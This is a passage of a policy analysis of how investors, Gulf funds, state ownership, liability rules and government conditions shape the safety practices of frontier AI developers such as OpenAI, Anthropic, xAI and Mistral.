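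The clearest safety term between a funder and a developer comes from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. But Microsoft, the funder, was also in a hurry to improve its search engine, and in late 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft admitted this in 2024.

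Other funders have attached conditions that had little to do with safety or even rewarded speed. Amazon's last $35bn for OpenAI depended on the company listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence. In 2025 SoftBank could halve a planned $40bn investment unless OpenAI became a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI did so that October, and the safety terms came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the change in court. Delaware's attorney general required directors to set aside shareholders' returns when deciding safety questions, and a committee of OpenAI's non-profit parent kept the power to halt a release.

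### Anthropic and Gulf money

In 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500m and was by then worth more than $1bn. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Semafor describes the refusal as covering the whole region, but it can't have done so in practice, because the largest buyer was a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

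Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff on 20 July 2025 that the company would now seek Gulf investment. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes his leaked message. He put the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and thought staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He accepted that the decision would enrich "dictators" but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

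In the message, which Wired obtained, Amodei still opposed large training centres in the Gulf because an authoritarian government could seize or exploit them. He thought a purely financial investor would get only a share of the profits, so Anthropic would see how much it could raise without agreeing to anything else and refuse any further demands. He added that rivals were already taking Gulf money and that Anthropic couldn't stop them by abstaining.

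The best argument against the decision, which Amodei partly conceded, is that a fund without votes still has some influence if it might invest again, because the developer would rather not upset it. Critics also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* cited Amodei's earlier view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the message with the company's founding promise to put safety first.

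MGX and Qatar's QIA both later invested. In hindsight Anthropic could have done without their money, but Amodei could hardly have known that. Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $61.5bn in March 2025, less than a fifteenth of what it was worth 14 months later. But a developer could use the argument to justify taking almost anyone's money, since more capital always makes it easier to stay at the frontier.

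Neither fund is known to have a board seat or to have asked for a data centre in return. Soft power would be hard to detect, though. For example, Anthropic might stay silent about an export deal it would otherwise have criticised.

### Safety ratings by funder

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the institute averaged the grades. In the table, 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

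| Developer | Score | Grade | Main sources of money by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Technology companies, private and Gulf funds |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Technology companies, private and Gulf funds |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Alphabet's other businesses |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Its own advertising |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D− | City governments, stock market |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | Alibaba's other businesses |
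| xAI | 0.65 | F | SpaceX, private and Gulf funds |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Its founder's hedge fund |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Private investors, some public money |

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the three developers in MGX's portfolio, have an average score of 1.86, almost twice the other six developers' average of 0.98. This doesn't show that Abu Dhabi's money makes developers careful. Of the 84 possible groups of three among the nine developers, seven score at least as well as MGX's, so a random pick would do this well about one time in 12. MGX also picks developers that are doing well, and those can afford more safety staff.

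Developers with the same kind of funding also differ widely in their safety ratings. Google DeepMind and xAI both get their money from a parent company, but Google DeepMind came third and xAI seventh. All three Chinese developers did badly, yet DeepSeek, the worst of them, had no outside shareholders when the evidence was collected. The reviewers thought the Chinese ratings largely reflected the country's regulations. Chinese state money comes with Chinese law and a habit of publishing less about safety, so a sample of nine companies is too small to separate their effects.

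Changes in grades over time are a slightly better test, but they don't help much either. The Future of Life Institute had graded xAI a D in December 2025, before Humain invested $3bn and xAI merged with SpaceX. DeepSeek fell from D to F over the same period without changing its funder, while Anthropic took money from MGX and kept its C+.

Whether a developer publishes a safety framework is linked more closely to its nationality than to its funding. These frameworks explain how a developer will manage the risks of stronger models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The index's reviewers found none from the three Chinese developers and told Mistral to publish a full one.

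The leading developers' safety frameworks have weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause development. Some have made their promises depend on what competitors do. If a leader promises to pause only while no competitor continues, a funder that keeps one reckless rival near the frontier can release the leader from its promise.

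### Who can pay for an accident?

In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters a poor company less than a rich one.

Suppose $50m of extra testing would cut the chance of a $10bn accident from 2% to 1%. The tests prevent $100m of expected harm, so a developer that could pay the full damages should run them. A developer worth $2bn can't lose more than $2bn, so the tests are worth only $20m to its owners, who will skip them. Any owners with less than $5bn at stake would make the same choice. Shavell also pointed out that such companies have little reason to buy liability insurance, since it would mostly cover damages they could never pay.

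By this reasoning, strategic money can make a developer more careful by giving it more to lose, and another $3bn would be just enough for the small developer. But the effect disappears if the developer spends the money on a model that fails or expects the funder to pay its damages. Even Anthropic's funding would cover only a small part of the damage from a $10tn disaster.

Rich backers attract lawsuits. Families who sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers also sued Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. An ordinary shareholder faces much less legal risk. If OpenAI caused an accident, for example, MGX would normally lose no more than its stake in the company.

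State ownership can weaken liability further. American courts generally can't hear cases against foreign states, or companies they directly majority-own, except over commercial activity. A foreign state's minority stake in OpenAI doesn't give the company immunity. A state laboratory such as Abu Dhabi's TII might claim immunity, but probably not for models it sold to American customers. The commercial exception doesn't always defeat immunity, though. In a long case over defective Chinese drywall, an American judge dismissed the claims against the state-owned parent company in 2016, and a subsidiary later agreed to pay $248m.

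Governments also enforce rules less strictly against organisations they own. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned American utilities and hospitals broke clean-air and drinking-water rules more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. A ministry that has staked its reputation on a national AI champion could be tempted to show it similar leniency.

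### The champions and the EU AI Act

The EU's negotiations over its AI Act are a test of whether national champions get gentler rules. In November 2023, late in the talks, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding requirements for makers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied against the requirements, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in the company.

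Public ownership doesn't explain this well. The French state owned part of Mistral, but Germany took the same position on behalf of Aleph Alpha, whose money was mostly private. Hope for a domestic champion was apparently reason enough to take it. American developers had also lobbied to soften the act, but they had no government in the negotiations to argue for them.

The champions got only part of what they wanted. The final law requires every maker of general-purpose models to publish some information, with exemptions for open models, and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks. Mistral still came last in the safety index, below Chinese and American companies with no European regulator at home. Reviewers complained, among other things, that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, a position that also serves the company's interest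 in having fewer rules.

### Have ordinary investors rewarded safety?

The pressure that return-seeking investors have put on OpenAI has been over its valuation. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some of them reduced their commitments in October 2026 because of a sell-off in AI shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, the venture firm Thrive and the strategic investor Microsoft both wanted him back. The board had complained of a lack of candour, but both investors seem to have taken their position before finding out what the board meant.

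Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They bought the shares anyway, which makes sense in purely financial terms, because a disaster that would ruin every other investment too is no reason to prefer another company's shares. Shareholders who wanted more caution couldn't outvote the founders.

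Insurers could in principle charge reckless developers more, but in late 2025 several American insurers, including WR Berkley, sought instead to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. The Financial Times reported around the same time that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle lawsuits. If they do, investors will have a direct interest in avoiding accidents, at least those small enough for the money to cover. Lenders and credit agencies have worried about how much technology companies are spending, not about how well they test their models.

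Customers offer better evidence. Fortune attributes Anthropic's popularity with businesses partly to its focus on safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that businesses and governments tend to buy more cautiously than consumers, who can't easily judge a model's risks. (The head of CNAS is also a trustee of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board.) But when a developer uses its best models internally, it has no customer to satisfy, and those uses may be the most dangerous.

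Governments aren't always cautious customers. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company confirmed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). Contract talks had failed because Anthropic wouldn't drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic could withstand the punishment because its revenue kept growing quickly, but a smaller developer with one big government customer might have given in.

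### Conditions from Washington

The strictest terms on Gulf AI money have come from the United States, which controls access to the chips. When Microsoft invested $1.5bn in Abu Dhabi's G42 in 2024, its president joined G42's board and G42 gave binding security assurances. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei's equipment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements.

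These terms worked because Abu Dhabi had no other source of comparable chips. They are mainly meant to keep hardware and technology away from China. That also makes models harder to steal, but the terms don't require anyone to test models. CNAS recommends also attaching basic safety conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure.

At home, the US government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord, which commits them to internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord is officially described as "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it in court. The White House has been considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's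 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

In early December the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and board committees should aim to meet by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

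Nvidia is the only signatory that is mainly a funder and supplier. Amazon, Microsoft, SoftBank and MGX haven't signed, so none of them has promised to stop funding a developer that fails its audit.

### What would make a condition bind

A government that wanted safety in return for its money would need a requirement that outsiders can check, such as a named set of tests before release. It should also publish the requirement, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has met terms they aren't allowed to read. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked President Trump in September to release the framework under which federal officials review frontier models, because the process was confidential.

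The government must then withhold enough money that the developer expects to lose more by breaking the rule than it would gain. Suppose the government withholds $1bn until the developer passes an audit. The audit has an 80% chance of catching a breach, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that ministers would then refuse to pay. The developer's expected loss from breaking the rule is $400m (80% × 50% × $1bn), so it will break the rule whenever doing so is worth more than that.

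The threat is weaker if private investors would replace the money. If the developer could raise the same $1bn elsewhere by giving up an extra $100m worth of shares, losing the funding would cost it only $100m, and the condition would deter shortcuts worth up to $40m. Canada could therefore demand less of a fast-growing Cohere than of a developer with no other source of funding.

But a developer with no other funder is also the hardest to refuse. If the government's $1bn is all that keeps it open, ministers who withhold the money may lose the champion they paid for, and the developer knows this. South Korea could drop Naver because it had other teams to fund. A government with only one champion could instead withhold money in small amounts, or redirect it to fixing whatever the auditor found. That would be easier to carry out than closing the company, and it wouldn't leave the developer short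 of cash just when it needed to spend more on safety.

Funders with stakes in several developers could also make the same demands of all of them, so that none would lose ground by agreeing. MGX is too small a shareholder to insist on this alone, but Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together might be large enough. They would first want to know whether competition law allows it. CNAS has asked the American government to clarify when AI companies may coordinate on safety.
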